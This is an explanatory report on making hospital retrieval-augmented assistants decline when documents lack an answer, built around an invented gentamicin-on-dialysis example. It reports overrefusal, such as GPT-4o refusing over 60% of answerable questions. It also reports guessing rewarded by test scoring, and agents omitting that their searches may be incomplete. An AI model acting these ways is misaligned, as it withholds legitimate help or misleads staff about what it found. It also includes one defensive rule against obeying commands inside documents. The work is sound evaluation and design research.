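A harder test gave much worse results. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from patients and 100 exam-style cases, and medical experts judged the first 16 passages retrieved for each. Only 21.8% of the passages contained a fact that a good answer needed, and for 31% of the questions, none of the 16 did. One patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, and the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy. Kim and colleagues searched a broad mixture of medical texts, and many of their questions needed several facts, so searching a well-kept set of hospital guidelines should give better results. Still, a hospital should measure recall on questions its own staff have asked.

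### Five results and no answer

Top-k retrieval returns the k highest-ranked chunks, whether or not any of them answers the question. For the question "What dose of gentamicin should I give a patient on dialysis?", the hypothetical hospital's search might return these invented passages.

| Score | Source | Passage | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | Gentamicin guideline, dosing | "In reduced kidney function, take the dose and interval from the table below." | The table stops short of dialysis |
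| 0.85 | Gentamicin guideline, blood tests | "Measure the gentamicin level before the second dose." | A dose |
| 0.83 | Vancomycin guideline | "For patients on haemodialysis, give the dose after the session." | The right antibiotic |
| 0.81 | Kidney unit handbook | "Dialysis removes some medicines, so check the timing of every dose." | The drug and the dose |
| 0.80 | Gentamicin guideline, safety | "Gentamicin can damage the kidneys and hearing. Review the need for it daily." | A dose |

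All five passages are on topic, and a careful pharmacist might want to read every one. A model could also combine them into an answer, taking the dose from the first and the timing from the third. Each half would have a source, but no document gives that dose for that patient. The scores don't show that the answer is missing either. A question about reduced kidney function, which the guideline does answer, might return the same first chunk with a similar score, so a minimum score that accepted that question would probably accept this one too.

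Kim and colleagues explain that this happens with embeddings because the search ranks passages by their similarity to the question, and the evidence that would answer a medical question may not resemble it closely. A test on legal questions suggests that a better search engine can even make it harder for the model to decline. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), researchers removed the passages that supported the answer, along with others on the same topic, and filled the context with ten different ones. The model refused to answer 95% of the time when those passages were random, but only 74% to 77% of the time when BM25 or a modern embedding search chose them, because the chosen passages were related to the question and led the model to give unsupported answers.

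### Choosing k

Retrieving more chunks (a larger k) lowers the risk of leaving out the one with the answer, but it also adds text that doesn't belong to the answer, some of which will look as if it does.

Prabha and colleagues compared retrieving 10, 20 and 30 chunks per question on development questions. With 10 chunks, the system occasionally missed relevant discharge instructions. With 30, the prompts were longer and sometimes contained redundant or conflicting information. They kept 20 as the best balance between finding the evidence and giving readable answers.

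Another hospital should consider chunk size before copying the k of 20, because the two together determine how much text the system retrieves. Twenty of the large Mayo chunks could total about 41,000 tokens, while 20 chunks of CareConnect's size would total only a quarter of that.

The benefit of retrieving more chunks can shrink quickly. In the NICE figures, going from five chunks to ten with reranking raised recall from 98.2% to 99.1%. Fewer than one question in a hundred gained its correct chunk, while five chunks were added to the context for every question. In the harder test by Kim and colleagues, a larger k also helped only slowly. Even 16 passages contained just 40.7% of the facts that the answers needed, and the share of retrieved passages that were relevant fell as k rose.

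A larger k can also make a model less willing to decline, so it would be a mistake to choose k by recall alone. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested this with questions about the video game Minecraft. The knowledge base was the game's wiki as of March 2025, and the 300 unanswerable questions concerned features that the wiki documented only later. Across the 11 models tested with both settings, giving ten chunks instead of five lowered the average rate of correct declines. Adding reranking together with automatic rewriting of the question also lowered the rate in all 12 models tested. These models could also use their parametric knowledge, which a hospital would forbid, so the size of the effect may differ there.

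A team can reasonably choose k, the number of chunks to retrieve, by collecting a few hundred real questions, having the document owners mark the chunks that answer them, and computing recall at 3, 5, 10 and 20. The smallest k beyond which recall hardly rises is a good starting point. The team should then test that k on questions the documents don't answer, and lower it if the system answers them anyway.

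### Letting the model search for itself

So far the software has searched once, with the question as typed. A model can also run the search itself, read what comes back and decide whether to look further. Enda and colleagues tested this with the documents of Hokkaido University Hospital, before their system went into use there in September 2026. Their 180 questions covered payment rules, clinical guidelines, a scale for grading side effects, and the hospital's manuals and computer help pages. The same model, Kimi K2.6, answered every question three times under each of three conditions:

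- without any documents;
- with a single BM25 search, which returned ten chunks of 2,000 characters;
- with repeated search, in which the model could list folders, search for words, open documents and run small programs over the whole collection.

There were six types of questions. Most asked for a single fact or for facts from several documents. Others required the model to read a figure or table, identify the right edition of a document, or find and count every item that meets a condition, such as all payment categories with a certain length of stay. The collection did not contain the answer to 18 of the questions.

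| Question type | Questions | No documents | Single search | Repeated search | Time with repeated search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact | 73 | 1.4% | 96.3% | 100% | 13 s |
| Several documents | 39 | 0.9% | 91.5% | 98.3% | 19 s |
| Filtering and counting | 30 | 0% | 16.7% | 87.8% | 64 s |
| Answer not in the collection | 18 | 100% | 96.3% | 96.3% | 42 s |
| Figure or table | 11 | 0% | 81.8% | 100% | 16 s |
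| Right edition | 9 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 28 s |
| All | 180 | 10.7% | 81.3% | 97.2% | 26 s |

Repeated search beat single search by 15.9 percentage points overall, and about three quarters of that gap came from the 30 filtering and counting questions. On the other 150, repeated search scored about 99% and single search about 94%. Single search works badly for counting because the answer depends on every matching item, and ten chunks may hold only some of them. On counting questions, single search got none of 21 answers right when it found only part of the evidence, and only 12 of 32 when it found all of it.

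Across all question types, the single search returned none of the necessary evidence in 31 cases. The model got all 31 wrong, and a better prompt would not have supplied the missing text.

The result for unavailable answers is less encouraging than the overall score. Both kinds of search handled 52 of 54 attempts correctly, and repeated search led by one attempt after the researchers corrected some of the automatic grader's errors. So the study gives no real evidence that searching again makes a model better at declining. The perfect score without documents means little, because the model then almost always replied that the information was unavailable. A system that declines every question would score 10% on the test overall.

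The advantage is likely to be smaller elsewhere. The team that built the document collection and the search tools also wrote the questions, starting from drafts by Anthropic's Claude models. The model received a guide to the collection and seven subject guides when it searched repeatedly, but none of these with the single search. Enda and colleagues had not tuned the single search, which used neither embeddings nor reranking. They also note that the overall gap depends on the mix of questions. Repeated search may add little in a hospital whose staff mostly look up single facts, but it could help a lot if they ask questions such as "which of our guidelines require a kidney test first?"

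### "Not found yet" and "not there"

One failed search is weak evidence that the documents hold no answer, since the search may have used the wrong word. Several different failed searches are stronger evidence. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, work this out with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Let p be the chance, before any search, that the answer is in the records, and let a be the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After m failed searches, the chance that it is there after all is

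p(1 − a)ᵐ / (1 − p + p(1 − a)ᵐ)

Suppose that 80% of staff questions have an answer in the documents and that each search finds an existing answer 70% of the time. After one failed search, the chance that the answer exists is still 55%, so declining would be wrong more often than right. After two failures the chance is 26%, and after three it is 10%. A fourth search would succeed only about 7% of the time, so a busy doctor would probably do better to ring the pharmacist.

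The formula assumes that the searches fail independently. Repeating a search with the same words returns the same chunks and adds no information. In the gentamicin case, the second search could use "haemodialysis" and "renal replacement therapy", and the third could open the contents page of the kidney unit's folder. Similarly, when a search finds nothing in Enda and colleagues' system, the model tries other words or starts again from an index page that lists what a folder covers. A contents page is especially useful because it can show that a topic is absent, whereas a failed word search shows only that those words didn't match. But if the dialysis protocol is a scan without a text layer, every word search will miss it for the same reason.

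Searches based on the same wrong guess also fail together. Kim and colleagues had a model reason about each case first and then use that reasoning to search, which raised the share of relevant passages overall. In one child's case, however, the model's reasoning pointed to a parvovirus infection, so the search targeted evidence on that and missed the passages on the correct diagnosis, the tick-borne disease ehrlichiosis.

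Wang and colleagues' second assumption, that the system recognises a correct answer when it finds one, is riskier in a hospital. Each additional search could bring up a passage like the one on vancomycin, which the system could mistake for the answer. In the Minecraft tests by Thakur and colleagues, models correctly declined 56.4% of the unanswerable questions on average after a single search. Allowing up to two more rounds lowered this to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. The rate of correct declines fell significantly in 30 of the 40 combinations of model and setting and rose significantly in none. One model correctly declined a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube after the first search, but after searching further it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes.

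More searching also made the models more likely to claim that the thing in the question did not exist. Such replies rose from 13.8% to 17.5% of responses to the unanswerable questions. On a ward, replying "gentamicin has no dose on dialysis" instead of "I found no dialysis dose" could do harm.

Thakur and colleagues could not separate the effect of the follow-up searches from that of the extra text. The Hokkaido results show no such fall, perhaps because the model could consult contents pages and was told to rely only on the documents, or perhaps because 18 questions are too few to reveal one. A system that searches repeatedly therefore needs its own test on unanswerable questions, even if the single-search version has passed.

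The quality of the collection also matters. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* reports that models searched far more when the retrieved text was poor, which raised the cost to an average of 3.6 times that of using an up-to-date Wikipedia. Searching the open web gave the most accurate answers but made unanswerable questions harder to recognise, probably because the results were mixed. This is another reason to keep a hospital's collection small and clean.

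Declining takes longer than answering. In Hokkaido, the model took 42 seconds and about ten tool calls on a question with no answer in the collection, compared with 13 seconds and four or five calls on a question about a single fact. That is acceptable for a policy question at a desk, but long for a nurse at a bedside. A system could show immediately that its first search found nothing, then keep searching for a limited number of rounds while the user decides whether to wait.

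When the search ends, the user needs to know what it covered. Models often leave this out. *MExAS* (2026) examined the final messages of AI agents that had to find every relevant item in large collections. In 184 of 200 runs with OpenAI's Codex agent, the message did not acknowledge that the search might be incomplete. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did acknowledge it in 72 of 100 runs. Having ordinary software add this information from a record of the searches is safer. The doctor would then see which words the assistant tried and which folders it opened, and might notice that it never opened the kidney unit's folder.

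## Why models answer when the retrieved text lacks the answer

After the search, the model has the question and a handful of passages, and it can still decline. In the gentamicin example, it only has to recognise that none of the passages gives a dose for a patient on dialysis. Models often answer anyway, even when instructed to decline.

### What makes a context sufficient

Joren and colleagues call a context C sufficient for a question Q if and only if there is a plausible answer A′ to Q given the information in C. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, so a question about a dose needs a dose. The table applies the definition to some invented contexts.

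| Question | What the context holds | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| "What dose in reduced kidney function?" | The dosing table for reduced kidney function | Yes |
| "What dose on dialysis?" | The same table | No, because no dialysis dose follows from it |
| "What dose on dialysis?" | The table, and a kidney unit note telling staff to give the table's lowest dose after each session | Yes, because the two passages together give the dose |
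| "What dose in kidney failure?" | The table and a dialysis protocol | Yes, because the context answers both readings of the question |
| "What dose in kidney failure?" | Two different dosing tables that don't name their patients | No, because nothing shows which table applies |

The definition concerns only the text, so the context in the fourth row counts as sufficient even though the assistant should still ask whether the patient is on dialysis.

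### What the models of 2024 did

Joren and colleagues tested four models on questions from three public datasets. They used 452 questions from FreshQA, which tests time-sensitive facts and comes with hand-picked web pages, and 500 each from HotpotQA and Musique, where the answer often depends on facts from several passages. Gemini 1.5 Pro labelled each context as sufficient or insufficient to answer the question, and was right on 93% of 115 difficult cases that people had also labelled. In Musique, 55.4% of the questions had insufficient context, even though the dataset supplies its own passages. Another language model then sorted the replies into correct answers, wrong answers and declines.

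Three of the models declined less often once they received passages.

| Model | Declined without passages | Declined with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

Part of this fall is welcome, because the figures include questions that the passages did answer, and a model should decline fewer of those. The results for insufficient contexts alone are more worrying, because the models tended to answer wrongly more often than they declined, especially when the question needed several facts.

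With insufficient context, the models still answered 35–62% of the questions correctly. Joren and colleagues attribute most of these correct answers to parametric knowledge, but some were luck. A model that guesses on a yes-or-no question has an even chance of being right, and it can happen to pick the intended reading of an ambiguous question. In other cases, the passage supplied one of the needed facts and the model added the rest from its training. A few cases were labelling errors. This range is therefore a poor guide to how often a model would guess a dialysis dose correctly, since a dose is not a choice between two options.

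### What newer models do

Later studies disagree on whether retrieval makes a model less likely to decline. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* tested nine models, among them o4-mini and Kimi K2, on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Giving the models a search tool raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the rate of correct declines on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of that drop came from one small model, Hermes 3 with 3 billion parameters, whose rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models' rates fell by about 2.5 percentage points on average. The test differs from the hospital case because many of its questions, such as who won the 2030 World Cup, had no answer anywhere.

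Thakur and colleagues found the opposite in October 2026. In their Minecraft test, models correctly declined 17.1% of the unanswerable questions without retrieval and 56.4% after one search. The rate rose significantly in 38 of 40 combinations of model and setting. One likely reason is that retrieved text can show that the answer is missing. When asked how much protection copper horse armour gives, Gemma 4 31B replied that the text listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond armour. Llama 3.3 70B, working without documents, made up a figure of 8 points when the true value was 4. A guideline that lists the patients it covers may help a model in the same way.

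Even so, 56.4% leaves many wrong replies, and results are similar or worse in tests that explicitly instruct models to decline. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, October 2025) tested more than 30 models on answerable questions after altering the question or the text, for example by removing a fact or adding a contradiction. A refusal counted as correct only if the model also gave the right reason. With one document, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 73.0%. With several documents, it scored 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 47.4%. The scores with several documents are more relevant to a hospital assistant, which usually receives several chunks.

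This strict scoring makes the models look worse at detecting gaps than they are. In the single-document test, GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made, but it often gave the wrong reason. It also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. Missing information was the easiest flaw for models to identify, and a mismatch in the level of detail was the hardest, as when someone asks for a city's average income and the text gives two people's salaries.

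Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, told 12 open models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. Depending on the model, they still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of 300 questions with insufficient evidence. Some models also refused questions with sufficient evidence, up to 29.7% of them. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, answered 48.7% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 40.7% for the smaller Qwen3-14B.

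Buying a newer or larger model doesn't guarantee that it will decline when it should. Across their 27 models, Thakur and colleagues found no significant link between release date and correct declines. Among the 20 open models, larger ones answered more accurately but were not significantly better at declining. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help either. In Muhamed and colleagues' test, it improved Claude Sonnet 4's refusals by less than one percentage point. Models can also decline questions they have enough information to answer. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 declined 25.9% of such questions, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5. Most of the models in these studies are older or smaller than the best ones available in late 2026, so a hospital needs to measure how often the model it plans to use answers without support and how often it declines unnecessarily.

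### How the answers go wrong

Classifying errors helps a team decide what to repair. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) distinguish 16 types of error and sort them by the step that causes them. The hospital examples here are invented.

| Step | Types of error | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Chunking | Chunks too small; chunks too large; text separated from what explains it | The dosing table loses the line that excludes dialysis |
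| Retrieval | Relevant text missed; text only loosely related; words match but the meaning doesn't | The search finds the dialysis rule for vancomycin but not the one for gentamicin |
| Reranking | Right text ranked too low; wrong text ranked too high | The dialysis protocol comes sixth, and the model receives five chunks |
| Generation | Answering instead of declining; invented content; reliance on parametric knowledge; incomplete answer; misread text; true but beside the point; wrong order of events; wrong numbers | The model gives the dose for reduced kidney function to a patient on dialysis |

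Leung and colleagues used a language model to sort 832 wrong answers from their own test system, which covered finance, law and medicine. The model attributed 229 to missed retrieval, 207 to text separated from its explanation and 178 to misread text. It classified only six as "answering instead of declining", but that count is misleadingly low. The correct reply is "unable to answer" in four of the paper's examples, yet three of those illustrate other error types, such as chunks that are too large. The model's choice of error type also matched the human choice only 40.3% of the time.

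When the researchers improved the chunking and passed more chunks to the model, wrong answers fell from 832 to 534, but errors at the generation step rose from 272 to 288. A hospital that improves its search will therefore still have to address these generation errors, and five of them matter most for getting the system to decline.

Answering from a near match, such as the table for reduced kidney function, is probably the most dangerous error. In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) studied a similar error. They asked models which disease a drug treats and gave them a page that named the exact disease, only the broader family of diseases, or neither. One answer option was that the page didn't contain enough information. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters declined 13.8 percentage points less often when the page named only the family than when it named neither. About half of the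 additional answers were wrong.

To check the cause, Rayeed and colleagues edited pages that named the disease. With the question unchanged, models declined 17.4 points less often when the edit replaced the disease's name with the name of its family than when it deleted the sentence. In one case, the expected answer was pneumonia caused by the bacterium *Klebsiella*, but the page on the antibiotic moxifloxacin mentioned only pneumonia. All five models tested chose a specific bacterial pneumonia instead of declining. The models were small and the questions multiple-choice, so the numbers may not carry over to a hospital assistant, but the edits are good evidence that a broader term can itself prompt an answer. For example, the term "kidney failure" could prompt an answer to a question about dialysis.

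A model can also fill the gap from parametric knowledge. If the guideline gives no dialysis dose, the model may supply one it learned from a textbook and add a link to the guideline. Even if the dose is right, the guideline doesn't contain it, and a doctor who doesn't open the link will think the hospital has approved the dose.

Merging happens when the context covers different groups of patients. Suppose a nurse asks about a ten-year-old, and the search returns one guideline for adults and another for newborns. The model could take the dose per kilogram from one and the dosing interval from the other. In a legal example from Leung and colleagues, the model was asked for the sentences of two defendants. It gave one defendant's sentence correctly but paired it with the other's right to appeal, because it treated the two cases as related.

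Sometimes the context contains the answer and the model misses it. The model may give the dose but leave out the blood test that the same paragraph requires. Joren and colleagues also found that models gave wrong answers when the context was sufficient, often because they failed to combine several facts. A model may also decline even though the dialysis protocol is the fourth of five chunks. Users can't tell this from a correct decline, so a high rate of declining doesn't show that a system is careful.

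The last error is accepting a false premise. If a nurse asks how long to wait after the second loading dose and the guideline has only one loading dose, any waiting time in the reply is wrong. Leung and colleagues don't list this as a separate type of error, but Muhamed and colleagues include it in their tests. In the over-searching study, models handled false premises correctly 69.6% of the time without access to search and 60.7% of the time with it.

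A model can also reject a true premise. Qwen3 32B's answer to the Minecraft player stated that copper horse armour was "not a recognized item" and so gave no protection. A hospital assistant might make the same mistake about a drug licensed last month.

### Why models guess

One explanation, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue for in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, is that training and common tests reward guessing more than admitting uncertainty. Many tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a decline. A model with a 20% chance of being right then scores 0.2 points on average by guessing and none by declining. If the test deducted one point for a wrong answer, the same guess would average 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, and declining would be the better choice. Developers who select models using tests that don't penalize wrong answers will tend to select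 models that guess.

Larger models answer better but don't decline better, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. There is also direct evidence that training matters. Muhamed and colleagues compared the open model OLMo 2 before and after further training on which of two replies is preferable. The further training improved refusal accuracy at every model size and more than tripled it at 7 billion parameters. Thakur and colleagues tested a small model that researchers had trained specifically to decline. That training made the model more cautious, but not good at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. It correctly declined 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the original model, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

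Another problem, described by Chen and colleagues, is that a model rewarded for correct answers and penalised for wrong ones learns which questions it can answer from its parametric knowledge, whatever passages the prompt contains. This prepares it poorly for questions about a hospital's own rules, where the right reply depends entirely on the passages.

The other explanation is that models treat text on the right topic as evidence. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context may raise a model's confidence. The over-searching study offers some support. It sorted the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated there was none. Six models declined 16–20% of the time when all the documents seemed to support an answer, and 89–99% of the time when all of them indicated there was none. The questions in the two groups differed,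 so the documents may not explain the whole gap.

Only 13–22% of the documents the search returned were of the helpful kind. Guidelines have the same bias, because they describe what staff should do and rarely list what they don't cover. This is another reason for owners to write down those gaps.

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) compares the effects of missing and misleading evidence in a controlled experiment. Three small models received the same questions with different passages and an instruction to decline if the context was insufficient. When the passages were related but lacked the answer, the models answered at most 3% of the questions. When one passage contained a planted wrong answer, they answered 41.6%. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error and 3% were correct.

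The 3% looks far better than the results of Chen and colleagues, whose models answered at least 40% of questions with insufficient evidence. The likely reason is that Setiawan removed all the supporting passages, whereas Chen and colleagues often left part of the evidence in place or used questions written to fit the passage closely. Small models seem to decline when the evidence is plainly absent but struggle to do so when the text comes close to an answer. The planted error resembles a withdrawn guideline that is still in the knowledge base. An instruction to decline when information is missing doesn't protect against either, because nothing appears to be missing.

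Earlier turns of a conversation can also make a model less likely to decline. In the over-searching study, GPT-4o-mini declined fewer unanswerable questions after a series of answerable ones. A nurse who has just received five good answers may therefore be more likely to get a bad answer if the documents don't cover the sixth question, and will probably be more inclined to trust it.

### What medical experts found at each step

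Most of these tests used general questions and automatic grading. Kim and colleagues instead used 200 patient and exam-style questions and had 18 medical experts review the results. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B answered each question with and without retrieval. Each question had a list of facts that a good answer needed, 1,924 facts in all. The experts checked which of these facts the search had found, which passages the models cited, and what appeared in the answers.

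Few of the retrieved passages were relevant, and the models then made poor use of those that were.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cited passages that were relevant | 41.3% | 43.0% |
| Relevant passages that the model cited | 48.5% | 27.4% |
| References that matched no retrieved passage | 11.1% | 34.5% |
| Factual answers without retrieval | 68.0% | 39.5% |
| Factual answers with retrieval | 62.0% | 38.5% |

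Retrieval therefore made GPT-4o's answers less accurate. In one case, the model stated that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen. The passage it cited mentioned 400 mg only because researchers had used that dose to study how the body handles the drug, and the study didn't address safety.

Besides adding false statements, poor retrieval can lead a model to leave out facts it would otherwise include. When the search missed a needed fact, Llama 3.1 8B included it in 39.4% of cases, compared with 46.7% for the same facts without retrieval. For GPT-4o the rate fell less, from 58.1% to 56.4%. When the model had the evidence and cited it, the rate rose to 66.8% for GPT-4o and 57.1% for Llama.

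Kim and colleagues then improved the search queries and filtered out irrelevant passages. On average, this beat ordinary retrieval for all nine models they tested, but the strongest ones still did no better than without retrieval. On 1,278 published clinical cases, ordinary retrieval lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by five percentage points, and the improved version lowered it by one. The researchers suggest that strong models already hold much of the medical knowledge in such tests, and that the tests rarely cover the hospital's own protocols or a patient's records, where retrieval is most useful.

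Models can misread a passage even when it is the right one. For *CARE-RAG*, Potluri, Rasgon and colleagues (2025) wrote 33 questions about written exposure therapy, a short treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. The models received each question with correct passages, with correct passages plus distracting ones, and with misleading passages. Thirteen of the 18 models listed got every multiple-choice question right, but none scored above 90% on the yes-or-no questions. Many of the models answered that a therapist could give feedback on the patient's writing in the first session. Therapists typically give no specific feedback then, but they may comment on things like how long the patient wrote. The test is small, and its main table doesn't separate results for the three kinds of passages, so it can't show how much the misleading ones reduced accuracy. The test does show that models have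 trouble applying a rule with a narrow exception, and hospital guidelines contain many such rules.

### Should the system withhold a correct answer?

If a strong model would often be right without the documents, making it decline withholds answers it could have given. A doctor on a night shift may ask something that any medical textbook answers, and a reply that the hospital's documents don't cover it will seem obtuse. In *MuninAI* (2026), a test of an assistant for research groups, Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8 treated the information as unavailable and declined when the search missed the right document. As a result, they did worse overall than with no documents at all. Joren and colleagues likewise warn against declining every time the context is insufficient, because the system would lose many correct answers, and prefer to combine a check of the context with the model's own confidence.

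This argument works well for general question answering, but in a hospital a correct general answer can be wrong locally. Hospitals differ in how they dose gentamicin and when they measure its level, and a model can't have learned one hospital's unpublished protocol from its training. The model's confidence doesn't show whether its answer matches that protocol, because it reflects the textbook regimen.

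The reader also can't tell whether an answer came from the retrieved documents or from the model's general knowledge. Citations don't reliably show the source when more than half of the cited passages are irrelevant, as in the study by Kim and colleagues. A doctor who doesn't know that a dose came from general knowledge has no more reason to check it than any other answer.

These points seem decisive for doses, local procedures and anything else staff will act on directly. They are weaker for background questions, such as what haemodialysis does, where local rules hardly matter and an error is less likely to reach a patient. A hospital that wants to answer these questions could provide a separate general reference tool that staff open deliberately. Mixing general answers with answers from the hospital's documents in one reply is riskier, even with labels, just as adding a guess to a decline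 is risky.

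## Telling the model to say "I don't know"

The easiest way to make a model decline is to tell it to. Software puts the same instructions into every prompt, and a team can rewrite them in an afternoon without retraining the model. Tests by Chen and colleagues showed that models often ignore a bare instruction to decline. A hospital still needs a precise instruction, because it can't test whether a model declines correctly until it has defined when the model should decline.

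### A short instruction, line by line

For the gentamicin assistant, the instruction could read as follows.

> Answer questions from hospital staff using only the numbered passages below.
>
> 1. You may use general knowledge to understand the question, but take every fact in your answer from the passages.
> 2. After each statement, give the number of the passage that supports it.
> 3. Check that the passages cover the drug, the patient group and the situation in the question. If they cover only a similar case, treat the answer as missing. Do not adapt a rule written for other patients or another drug.
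> 4. If the passages do not answer the question, write "I did not find this in the documents I searched." Then state what the closest passage covers. Do not estimate.
> 5. If the answer depends on a detail that the user has left out, ask for that detail.
> 6. Begin with one status word: ANSWERED, PARTLY, ASK or NOT_FOUND.

Line 1 keeps what the model learned in training out of the answer. Line 2 requires a citation after each statement because a single link at the end of a reply doesn't show which sentences it supports. With a numbered citation after each statement, a reader can check a single claim, such as a dose, and easily spot any sentence that lacks a citation.

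Line 3 matters most for near-scope questions, where a general instruction to decline often fails. Naming the features to compare gives the model something definite to check. These features vary between assistants, and for a collection of hospital policies they might be the site and the staff member's role. The line still allows the model to combine passages that cover the case, such as a kidney unit note that refers to the table.

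The fixed sentence in line 4 helps users recognise a decline at a glance, and it reports only the search result.

Enda and colleagues published the full instruction from their test at Hokkaido University Hospital, and it has many of the same parts. The model must use only documents it has consulted as evidence, state when something is not in the collection, and end with a short answer and the location of each document. It must also check the edition, date and scope of application, which comes closest to line 3 above. The rule that the model must not carry out commands it finds inside the documents would be a sensible addition to the gentamicin instruction.

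The Hokkaido instruction also forbids the model to guess hospital-specific values, but this rule applies only when the model has received no documents. In the gentamicin case, the model has received five passages, but none of them contains the dose. A hospital that copies the rule should extend it to passages that don't contain the value. The phrase "hospital-specific values" is worth keeping because it covers doses, time limits and telephone numbers, and a model can invent plausible versions of all three. Enda and colleagues did not compare wordings, so their good results don't show how much any single line contributed.

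### Why the reply needs a status word

Software can't reliably tell from ordinary sentences whether a model has declined. When Enda and colleagues rechecked 2,700 automatically graded replies, they found 18 errors. In some, the grader had counted a refusal as a correct answer because the Japanese phrase for "cannot be confirmed" contains the phrase for "cannot", which was an accepted answer. In eight others, it had rejected a correct reply because the reply expressed a negative in words missing from its list.

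A status word avoids this problem, and each status can trigger a different step.

| Status | When the model should use it | What the software does next |
|---|---|---|
| ANSWERED | The passages answer the whole question | Shows the answer with its links |
| PARTLY | The passages answer one part | Shows that part, marks what is missing and adds a contact |
| ASK | A detail from the user decides the answer | Shows the question and waits |
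| NOT_FOUND | The passages don't answer the question | Adds a record of the search and a contact, and saves the question for the document owner |

Software can also check the reply's text against its status. If the status is NOT_FOUND but the reply contains a number followed by "mg", the model has probably included a guess even though it declined to answer, and the software can withhold the reply.

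### A bad and a good reply

The search for the doctor's dialysis question returned five passages, among them the gentamicin dosing table and a rule for giving vancomycin after dialysis. A bad reply might read:

> For a patient on dialysis, give the lowest dose in the gentamicin table after each session [1, 3]. Consult a pharmacist if in doubt.

Both citations lead to real passages, but the table excludes dialysis patients and the timing rule is for vancomycin. The advice to consult a pharmacist doesn't fix this, because the reply gives the doctor no reason to doubt the answer.

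A good reply would be:

> I did not find this in the documents I searched. The gentamicin guideline (version 4) covers normal and reduced kidney function, but gives no dose for patients on dialysis [1]. I searched the adult guidelines and the kidney unit handbook for "gentamicin", "dialysis" and "renal replacement therapy". Please ring the on-call pharmacist or the kidney team before prescribing.

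The good reply leaves out the table's lowest dose, even as background. Quoting it would be accurate, but a hurried doctor could easily take it as a suggestion. Software rather than the model should add the contact details and the search record, because the model might invent a telephone number.

### What instructions achieved at the Mayo Clinic

The best-known figures for declining in a hospital setting are probably too favorable. In July 2026, Prabha and colleagues compared four versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as an assistant for patients recovering from surgery: the plain model, one with RAG, one with fine-tuning, and one with both. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen examples. The team used 450 questions and answers about recovery for training and another 150 to check progress.

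The test had 120 in-scope questions, 20 of them describing emergencies, and 30 out-of-scope questions. Three clinicians judged the replies by majority vote, without knowing which version had produced them.

| Version | In-scope questions answered correctly (of 120) | Out-of-scope questions correctly refused (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 102 | 0 |
| RAG | 110 | 27 |
| Fine-tuning | 109 | 30 |
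| Fine-tuning and RAG | 116 | 30 |

The jump from 0 to 27 or 30 refusals is weak evidence of what RAG or fine-tuning contributed. The plain model received only the question, while the three other versions also received explicit instructions on refusing, with prescribed wording. The comparison did not include a plain model with the same instructions, so their effect can't be separated from that of the documents or the training.

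The out-of-scope questions were also easy, because they had nothing to do with recovery from surgery. None was a near-scope question like the one about dialysis.

All 50 emergency and out-of-scope questions had also appeared, word for word, in the validation set. The models did not train on these questions, but the team used the validation set to decide when to stop training and how to tune the search. Prabha and colleagues therefore describe the results as compliance with refusal instructions on types of question seen in advance.

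Even a perfect score on 30 questions doesn't rule out frequent errors. A system that wrongly answers one such question in ten would still get all 30 right about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). The difference between 27 and 30 was not statistically significant.

A second study from the Mayo Clinic allows a fairer comparison because all its systems had the same refusal instructions. *Graph-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Postoperative Patient Question Answering* (Prabha, Collaco and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary RAG, a knowledge graph, and a combination of the two. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between items, such as a symptom and the complication it may indicate.

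| System | Clinical questions handled correctly (of 220) | Emergencies among them (of 20) | Out-of-scope questions correctly refused (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph only | 112 | 13 | 28 |
| Ordinary RAG | 212 | 15 | 25 |
| Both combined | 214 | 15 | 28 |

The difference between 25 and 28 refusals is too small to justify building a graph. The graph-only system refused as many out-of-scope questions as the combined one but mishandled almost half of the clinical questions, so a system can refuse out-of-scope questions well and still answer clinical ones poorly. The out-of-scope questions again came from topics such as weather, sport and shares.

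Two rules in the graph study would concern a hospital that expects near-scope questions. If a system declined even though the search had found some evidence, the software made it try again. If the combined system declined a question on a critical topic such as medication but ordinary RAG had an answer, the software used that answer. Both rules reduce false refusals, but for a question like the one on dialysis, they could replace a correct decline with a dose for the wrong patients. A test without near-scope questions cannot detect this problem.

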